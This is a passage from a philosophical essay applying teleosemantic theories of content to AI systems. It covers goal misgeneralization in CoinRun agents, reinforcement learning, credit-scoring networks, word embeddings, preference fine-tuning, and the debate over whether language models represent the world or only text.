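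More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two components of their agents, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall passable. The actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to assign a high value to being at the wall.

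More recent experiments suggest that such preferences have some order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and used each agent's choices to score the objects. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, though nothing in training had required consistent preferences.

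The agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. We'd expect this from the two-cue network, which learns less about one cue when the other already predicts the target.

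*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying condition goal-environment ambiguity. Two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour elsewhere, so success in training can't show which goal an agent has.

### What it takes to have a goal

Belief-like content differs from goal-like content as an inventory differs from a shopping list. A goal that doesn't match the world is unfulfilled rather than false, and fulfilling it still requires action.

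Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning gives a system goals, while supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with correct answers, does not. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained by supervised learning, seems to meet Dretske's conditions for belief and action. Some pattern in the network presumably correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected it to the label "panda" because of this correlation. But Butlin thinks AlexNet has only a function, as a heart does, and no goals. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and training compares each answer only with the correct label for that picture.

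A reinforcement learner's actions affect what happens to it next, so it can learn to do something now for the sake of a later reward. One common method, Q-learning, adjusts the estimated value of an action by a fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards. Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose taking the coin is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The jump that brings the agent within reach of the coin brings no immediate reward, but its estimated value rises towards 9, and the value of the jump before it rises towards 8.1. The agent thus learns to jump because jumping leads to the coin. The CoinRun agents used a different algorithm, which also passes credit back to earlier actions. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues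 that systems which also use a model of their environment to search ahead may be capable of something like acting for reasons.

Butlin's distinction is plausible and gives us a reason to say that a CoinRun agent has a goal, but we can't use it to determine whether that goal is the coin or the end of the level.

### The coin or the end of the level?

Langosco and colleagues identify an agent's goal by finding the reward that its behaviour would best serve. This method suggests that the agent's goal is to move right. It's a sensible way to predict the agent, but it leaves out why the agent came to behave as it does, which is what determines content according to teleosemantic theories.

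Indicator theories don't help much with goals, because a goal needn't correlate with anything that has happened yet. Nor do they help with the agent's belief-like states, since anything that indicated the coin in training also indicated the end of the level. Dretske's account of desire is more useful. On this account the agent would desire the coin, because the coin strengthened its connections, as food did for the bird. But Dretske identifies desire with the tendency to form such connections. The agent's tendency depends on the training program, so the agent loses it once training stops and the parameters are fixed. Dretske's account therefore seems to imply that a finished agent has no desires.

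For Millikan and Papineau, a goal's content depends on which result explains why the behaviour lasted. Moving right took the agent to the end of the level, which brought it to the coin, which earned the reward. Each step in this chain is a candidate for the goal's content, as in the dispute over the frog. Millikan's reasoning about frogs and food favours the coin, because moving right would have earned nothing without it. Papineau's rule that content follows the specific function of a part is harder to apply, because nobody has divided these networks into parts with separate jobs.

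Neander's theory is about perception, but if we apply its central idea here, the agent's states more plausibly represent walls, obstacles and directions than coins. Training can't have selected a sensitivity that the agent never had, and the critic's estimates showed little sensitivity to coins. The evidence isn't perfectly clear, because Langosco's agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

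Shea's theory favours getting the coin as the agents' function, because they achieved that outcome across many varied levels and feedback stabilised it. On this view, an agent that runs past the coin has failed, and we can explain the failure by supposing that an internal state represents the coin as at the end of the level.

So the agent may want the coin and be wrong about where it is, or it may want to move right and not be mistaken at all. Plantinga's story of Paul and the tiger also depends on adjusting beliefs and desires together. The passable wall is evidence that the agent wants to move right, because an agent that took the coin to be at the wall should have stopped there. The evidence isn't conclusive, since training had never taken the agent beyond a wall and so gave it no reason to stop. The coin helps explain why training produced this agent, but in a new level we should expect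 the agent to move right.

### Mistakes, faults and changed conditions

If a memory fault corrupts some of the agent's weights and it walks into an obstacle, it has malfunctioned. If an undamaged agent misjudges a jump in an ordinary level, it may have misrepresented the width of a gap without malfunctioning. When someone moves the coin, the agent is undamaged, but it is no longer in what Millikan calls Normal conditions, the ones under which its behaviour used to succeed. The agent misrepresents the coin's location if one of its states represents the coin as being at the end of the level. If its states represent only walls and directions, they may all be accurate.

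Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is incompetent. They compare how well the agent's path fits some goal with how well it fits a policy that has no goal. In a small grid world, they put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position, and at 0.07 for one that got stuck after they moved its starting point.

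In an example from Williams, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A language model that nobody has retrained still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model isn't broken. Its answer is wrong if its task is to name capitals, but right if its task is to predict what people will write.

### Cappelen and Dever on what makes a credit score mean anything

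In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but they don't answer her question. With different training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's politics. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the score's content depends on the network's relations to things outside it, including its history.

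Most philosophical theories of this kind rely on details of human life, so Cappelen and Dever try to remove whatever is peculiar to human beings. They choose among the resulting theories by asking which would give people interpreting an AI system the most knowledge. They use teleology to explain predication, which is applying a property to something, as when SmartCredit classifies Lucie as high risk. Roughly, an internal act counts as predication if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They suggest three possible sources for this function, without choosing among them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for an AI system, and the goals of people and the system taken together.

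The choice matters even in their own example. SmartCredit's designers intended it to measure creditworthiness, but training favoured agreement with the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. If the assessors had underrated some group of applicants, the network's low scores for that group would be inaccurate as measures of creditworthiness but accurate as predictions of assessors' scores. Designers' intentions can also be hard to identify. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agents for reaching the coin, but designed the training hoping that the agents would learn something else.

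Maximising the interpreters' knowledge is a reasonable guide for people interpreting a tool. It can't be the original source of content, though, because that knowledge already has content. This limitation matters less for Cappelen and Dever, who mainly want to show that theories of meaning can help people interpret AI systems.

### Does teleosemantics assume what it should explain?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises the more general objection that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu is interested in states that are about something, can be wrong by the system's own standards, and are used by the system in a way that is sensitive to what they are about. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose any such states. But selection can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use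 the state to guide behaviour, and Wu thinks this use already requires the kind of organisation we wanted to explain. Dretske's learning period faces the same difficulty. Wu doesn't deny that teleosemantics may correctly describe the contents of states in systems that already have representations.

A teleosemanticist can reply that a system can use a state before the state represents anything. When training begins, a network's later layers respond to its earlier ones in arbitrary ways, because the weights are random. Training then adjusts all the layers together, and the responses that last are mostly those that lower the loss. Nothing has to treat a state as a representation at any point in this process. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory in detail to an algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers. Mallory concludes that the lists,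 like a beaver's splash, both describe and direct, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear.

Wu would probably say that training of this kind produces only statistical encodings, whose use depends on their position among other encodings and not on what they are about. But no physical system responds to content directly. A frog's tongue muscles respond to nerve signals, and would respond the same way if the signals had a different history. If Wu's requirement rules out networks for this reason, it may rule out brains too.

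Wu argues more convincingly that we can't tell from a history of selection how much organisation a system needs before its states count as representations. Training gave the two-cue network a useful response to its inputs, but few people would say that a single sum of two numbers is about anything.

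## Do language models represent the world or only text?

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token. So even if training gives the model's internal states functions, those functions may concern only text. Suppose a model completes "Paris is in" with "France" because of some pattern in its activations. That pattern might represent where the city is, or only that "France" often follows those words, much as the firing of the frog's neurons might represent only a pattern on the retina.

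In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named this difficulty after Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. In 1990 Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who looks up one string of characters and finds only more characters. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but vectors that relate only to other vectors seem to have the same problem.

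Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts it and starts answering in place of one castaway. It cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the castaways might never notice the change. We therefore can't tell from good answers alone whether the octopus, or a language model, represents coconuts.

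### Two conditions for reference

People use the word "grounding" for links between words and sensory images, between words and other words, between a program and its database, and between two speakers trying to understand each other. All of these connect representations to further representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know what connects a representation to the thing it is about. Drawing on Millikan, Neander and Shea, they propose that a state refers to something if

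1. it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes; and
2. evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

They think language models easily meet the first condition. People who have been to Paris write about it, and their writing shapes the model. The chain is indirect, but so is the one that connects most of us to enriched uranium, which we know about only from what others have told us.

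One difficulty, according to Williams, is that people constantly write about things that are absent, long past, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This would matter a great deal if the model's states had to detect coconuts as the frog's cell detects flies, but it matters less for general facts. Texts about cities mostly put them in the right countries, so a model trained on those texts can carry information about where cities are.

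The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting tokens, from further functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They have to show that training selects for the further functions too.

### What predicting text rewards

Word2vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, shows how a vector can get its content entirely from text. It gives each word one vector, v, for when the word is the focus of attention, and another, u, for when it is a neighbour of some other word. In a common version, the algorithm takes a pair of words that occur close together in a text, such as "Paris" and "France", and several made-up pairs in which it combines "Paris" with words picked at random. It multiplies u and v, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score, u · v. The probability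 it gives to a pair's being real is σ(u · v), where σ is the same function that probes use to turn a score into a probability. It then changes v by

η(1 − σ(u · v))u for a real pair, and −ησ(u · v)u for a made-up one,

where η is the step size. If v for "Paris" is (0.5, 0) and u for "France" is (1, 1), the score is 0.5 and the probability 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, the real pair moves v to about (0.69, 0.19), which raises the probability to 0.71. The algorithm adjusts u in the same way. After a great many such steps, words that keep similar company have similar vectors.

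We can also work out where the scores end up. If the vectors are long enough and the algorithm picks its random words in proportion to how common they are, training pushes each score towards

u · v = ln[P(neighbour | word) / P(neighbour)] − ln k,

where k is the number of made-up pairs for each real one. The first term is Scarantino's measure of information, in natural logarithms instead of bits. If "France" is eight times as common near "Paris" as it is in general, and k is 2, the score approaches ln 4, or about 1.39, and the probability approaches 0.8. The vectors thus come to record how much one word tells us about which others are nearby.

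This explains Mallory's conclusion that such vectors describe contexts. The vector's consumer is the step that uses it to score possible neighbours, and this step succeeds if "Paris" occurs near the words that its vector favours. The vector also directs the step to rate those words highly. The city plays no part in this explanation. If Paris had been imaginary and people had written the same texts about it, the algorithm would have produced the same vectors and they would have worked just as well.

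A large language model has many layers between its word vectors and its output, so its states may do more than this. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can select for states that track the causes of text, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model would need less capacity to track one fact and use it to predict "Paris is in France", "the French capital" and "we took the train from Lyon to Paris without crossing a border" than to store all three as unrelated patterns. They make this claim only for limited domains, and their main example is the Othello network, whose internal model of the board helps it predict legal moves.

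*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models have trouble meeting the selection-history requirement, and that the activations of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together).

One way to support this conclusion is to look at cases where the texts are wrong. Suppose a sentence continues with a popular myth in 70% of the training texts and with the truth in the other 30%. If the model gives the myth a probability of p, its average loss is

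−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.7. The loss would be the same if the myth were true. So when what people write differs from how things are, pretraining favours what people write. Othello hides this difference because a list of moves can't be mistaken about the board. In fact, a program generated the games at random, so there need never have been a physical board for the lists to describe. The experiments are good evidence that a network can represent a structure it never sees directly, but the structure in question is one that the moves and the rules define.

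Yet "co-occurrence statistics" may understate what a large model tracks. If the same internal state helps a model predict a hundred differently worded sentences about Paris, it is more natural to say that the state represents what those sentences have in common than that it tracks some very complicated statistic. We could describe any state that helps predict text in the second way, just as we could describe a toad's estimate of size as tracking a long list of retinal images. But what the sentences have in common could be the fact that Paris is in France or the writers' belief that it is, and pretraining gives us little reason to prefer the first.

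### Maps of colours and capitals

Williams approaches the problem through structural correspondences like the one in the rat's map. Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. In a 2021 study of models trained only on text, the similarities among the models' activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" partly matched the similarities among the colours themselves.

The match might be a coincidence. It might also be a by-product of how people use colour words. That use reflects how colours are related, so a model that had mapped only the words would seem to have mapped the colours too. Williams therefore applies Shea's two requirements for exploiting a correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relations between the activation patterns, and the model must succeed at its task because those relations match relations in the world.

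A 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick provides some evidence on the first question. They gave models an example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models seemed to turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to the activations. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it moved towards "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism, but the results suggest that the models use a consistent relation between the vectors for countries and those for capitals.

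The second question depends on the model's task, which Williams, following Shea, identifies from its training. Pretraining strengthens a disposition to give probable continuations. The model's success at this depends directly on how well its internal relations match patterns of words, and only indirectly on whether they match geography. So if Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków, to use Williams's example, "Warsaw" could still be a good prediction. Fine-tuning on people's judgements makes a different task possible, because people judge answers by their meaning. Williams concludes that text-only models may well represent the world, but that researchers would have to establish this separately for each correspondence.

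The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that models trained on different kinds of data come to group things in increasingly similar ways because they are all approximating the same reality. This would suggest that language models represent the world and not only text. Researchers test for this similarity by checking whether two inputs close together in one model are also close together in another. Landau and Keren object that a match between two models doesn't determine what either one represents. They also cite a 2026 study in which much of the reported similarity disappeared after researchers allowed for chance matches.

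### What ratings reward

Suppose a judge now compares "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Belgium" and marks the first as more accurate. A common method called direct preference optimisation uses the loss

L = −ln σ(β(a − b)),

where a is how much the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability has risen since this stage of training began, b is the same for the rejected answer, and β is a constant. At first a and b are both 0, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "France" and halves that of "Belgium", and β is 1, then a − b is about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

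Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as their clearest case. When judges choose the more accurate answer, training keeps the internal states that help the model be accurate by carrying information about the world. Carrying that information thereby becomes the states' function, even if the model is sometimes wrong. *Are language models rational?* also concludes that such training can turn representations into beliefs by making truth part of the standard for their correctness. On that view, a model that has only been pretrained may represent things without believing anything.

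Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that it would be strange if fine-tuning determined whether a language model's states are about anything, because fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and pretraining accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate questions, since even simple animals have states with content. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that models' abilities increasingly depend on fine-tuning, which makes it less marginal than it was.

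Their view still has a consequence that some people will find hard to accept, and it is the same problem that Swampman raises. They imagine a model that goes through pretraining alone and, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same parameters as a model that has also learned from ratings. The two models would give identical answers to every question, yet any states that got their reference from the ratings in one model would lack that reference in the other.

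*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings. The loss fits this conclusion because, when the question is where Paris is, it depends on which answer the judge chose and not on the city's actual location. A judge who thought that Paris was in Belgium would have trained the model to say so. A frog's reward, by contrast, depends on what it actually eats, so a pellet that it mistakes for a fly doesn't feed it.

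But a reward that depends on someone's beliefs need not produce representations of those beliefs. A trainer teaching a sniffer dog to find explosives gives it a treat when she *thinks* it has found the hidden sample. If someone had secretly moved the samples, she would have rewarded the wrong behaviour. It would still be strange to say that the dog represents her opinions. The training works because her opinions are usually right, since she hid the samples herself.

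The analogy only partly supports Coelho Mollo and Millière. The dog can smell explosives whatever its trainer believes, while a text-only model learns about Paris only from what people have written. If a dog could do nothing except read its trainer's face, we might well say that it was tracking her beliefs. Shea's theory makes the problem worse, because it requires a correspondence to explain success without relying on a further correspondence. A model's match with geography explains why judges approve of its answers only because the judges' beliefs match geography too. If judges look up the answers, the reward matches the facts more closely, but it still depends on what the judges conclude.

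Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives a different answer by treating a language model as a model in the scientific sense, like a climate model. Ruyant argues that the model as a whole represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, and that its outputs are mostly fictitious examples of that class. This fits the way companies choose their training texts and rating instructions. Ruyant's view leaves open what the model's internal states represent, since a model might need to keep track of cities to produce appropriate text.

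### A borrowed connection to the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection but argues that it is the wrong kind. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal that has the detector also suffers from its mistakes. When judges rate a model's answers, the judges are in contact with the world, and the model receives only a number. The model therefore "borrows its world-connection" from them. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that people could freely alter the texts and ratings and so distort a model's only access to the truth.

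Cojocariu also objects to the first condition. The frog's cell stops firing if we take away the fly. A language model's states have fires and cities among their remote causes, but they don't change when the fires and cities do. Suppose settlers take a language model to Mars. Their use of words such as "heavy", "outside" and "storm" would soon change to suit their surroundings. The model would still suggest going outside for fresh air until someone trained it on texts that the settlers had written.

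The story makes the difference clear but doesn't show that the model's states are about nothing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth on Mars, and a map of Earth is still about Earth wherever it is. Human thoughts don't always change along with their objects, either. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that people refer to Napoleon and to black holes without having perceived them. The possibility of distortion also doesn't settle the matter, because an experimenter can feed a frog pellets and parents can lie to a child.

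Cojocariu also claims that no one would say a photograph of a cat refers to the cat. Stampe's example of a photograph that is of Judy and not of her twin suggests otherwise.

These objections rest on a different idea of grounding. Cojocariu holds that grounding consists in an organism's felt encounters with things that matter to it, and that words attach to those encounters only later. On this view, teleosemantics merely redescribes creatures that are already connected to the world through such encounters. If that is right, neither facts about a model's training nor tests conducted in language could show that its states are grounded. But a teleosemanticist has no particular reason to agree, since the theory was meant to explain how a frog's states can be about flies without assuming anything about what the frog feels.

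### Cameras and robot bodies

Cameras and bodies would give language models more than text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. They aren't necessary because a text-only model can meet both conditions. To show that they aren't sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss several systems that have them.

CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match pictures with captions. In each batch, training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and pushed the others apart. Training only improved its matching, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquired any function that concerns the things in the pictures. Some later systems connect an image processor to an already trained language model without changing the language model's parameters. This only links one set of vectors to another. SayCan also connects a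 language model to a robot. The model breaks a request for help with a spilled drink into steps such as finding a sponge, and the robot carries them out. But the language model never learned from the robot's successes and failures, so the connection did not change what its states represent.

Their verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument about pretraining. If tracking the causes of text is an efficient way to predict text, then tracking dogs should be an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with captions that mention them. Also, a photograph's connection to a dog doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the dog. CLIP seems at least as good a candidate for representing the world as a model that only predicts text.

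The teleosemantic case for representing the world is stronger for robots that learn from what they do. RT-2 and OpenVLA start from models pretrained on text and images, then learn to produce robot actions that achieve particular goals. Some of their states plausibly persist because they help the robot pick up the right object. Camera input matters in these systems because training links it to success.

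### Meaningful sentences without a mind

A language model's output, such as the sentence "Paris is in France", could mean something even if nothing inside the model does. Grindrod doubts that language models have the kind of intentionality minds have, but argues that their outputs are still meaningful because of how public languages work.

Grindrod draws on Gareth Evans's account of names and Millikan's account of proper functions. On Evans's account, some people know Paris directly and keep up the practice of calling it "Paris". Others have only picked up the name, but can use it to refer to the city because they take part in the same practice. A language model could take part as this second group does. On Millikan's account, words have proper functions, as hearts do. The word "Paris" survives because it helps people communicate about Paris. When a model produces the word, it produces another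 copy with the same history, and therefore the same function.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They also reject the reply that deferring to other speakers could replace them.

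Their first premise looks plausible if we imagine ants that happen to trace "Paris is in France" in the sand. The trail seems to mean nothing, perhaps because the ants didn't intend anything by it. But Millikan can instead say that it means nothing because it isn't copied from earlier words. The example gives us no reason to prefer the first explanation, and Millikan's doesn't apply to a language model's sentences, which do descend from earlier ones.

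A parrot is a harder case for Grindrod. It too copies words that people have used, and many of us would hesitate to say that it had told us anything about Paris. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* similarly warns that theories risk making reference look too thin if they trace a model's word through its training data to some person's use of it, and from there to an object. Grindrod could answer that the parrot's words have their ordinary meaning even though the parrot means nothing by them. If so, there is less disagreement about parrots than there seems to be, and the remaining dispute is whether a sentence can keep its literal meaning when its producer has no intentions at all.

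Whoever is right, the meaning of a model's sentences is weak evidence about its internal states. On Grindrod's account, "Paris is in France" could be a true sentence about Paris even if the state that produced it tracked only which words go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead derive the meaning of outputs from the states that cause them. Goldstein and Levinstein also make their claims about a model's activations, not its text.

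### When the world decides the reward

Developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. For example, an agent that plans train journeys might earn a reward only if the traveller arrives. If one of its states places Paris in Belgium, it may choose the wrong railway company and strand the traveller. The city's location then affects training through the outcome of the journey rather than through a judge's opinion, much as a fly's nutritional value affects the frog.

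The table shows what the main views imply about the internal state that leads a model to write "Paris is in France". The last column extends these views to a kind of training that most of them don't cover.

| View | After predicting text | After ratings for accuracy | After rewards for success in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content follows the strongest correlation | Patterns in text | Patterns in text | Patterns in the agent's inputs |
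| Consumer-based theory, as Mallory applies it | Contexts in which words occur | What judges accept, or where Paris is | Where Paris is |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Possibly where Paris is | Where Paris is | Where Paris is |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Which words occur together | What people believe about Paris | Probably where Paris is |
| Williams | Probably patterns in text | Possibly where Paris is | Where Paris is, if the model exploits the match |
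| Cojocariu | Nothing outside language | Nothing outside language | Nothing, without encounters of the model's own |

Paris can affect the model only through the model's inputs, so Roche and Sober's proof applies, and the theory in the first row can't count the model as representing Paris. Neander's theory could, but to apply it here, we would already need to know whether training selected the model's responses to text as a means of responding to the world. Cojocariu wouldn't accept even a robot's training as a substitute for experience, because the robot learns from large batches of data rather than from a series of encounters in which something is at stake for it.

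Whether task rewards depend on the world varies by task. If a program marks the agent's plans against a stored list of stations, the agent will learn whatever the people who compiled the list believed. If the agent practises on a simulated railway, its states may represent the simulation. A reward for writing software depends on whether a program runs correctly, which is itself a fact about the world, though people choose the tests and may choose badly.

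Task training also affects only the states that the tasks use. An agent that learns to repair software may never use its "Paris" state, which would then keep whatever content it got from earlier training, while its states about files and code acquire a function that concerns real files and code. So a single model could represent the world in some of its states and only text, or people's beliefs, in others.

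In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting recent systems are those whose training connects perception, action and success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics models. These models answer part of Cojocariu's objection, since what a robot sees changes as soon as a cup in front of it moves. Agents that search the web have a weaker connection to the world, because they see only text, but that text can change when the world does, as a timetable does when a train line closes.

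Such systems also make it harder to say what has the content. If an agent writes "the Lyon line is closed" in a file and reads it an hour later, the content might belong to the file, the model's activations or the whole process of writing and reading. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. They also suspect that some of these contents won't match any human concept. An agent that books trains might group Paris, Brussels and Milan because the same booking steps work for all three. Its state would then represent something real about those cities that nobody has a word for.
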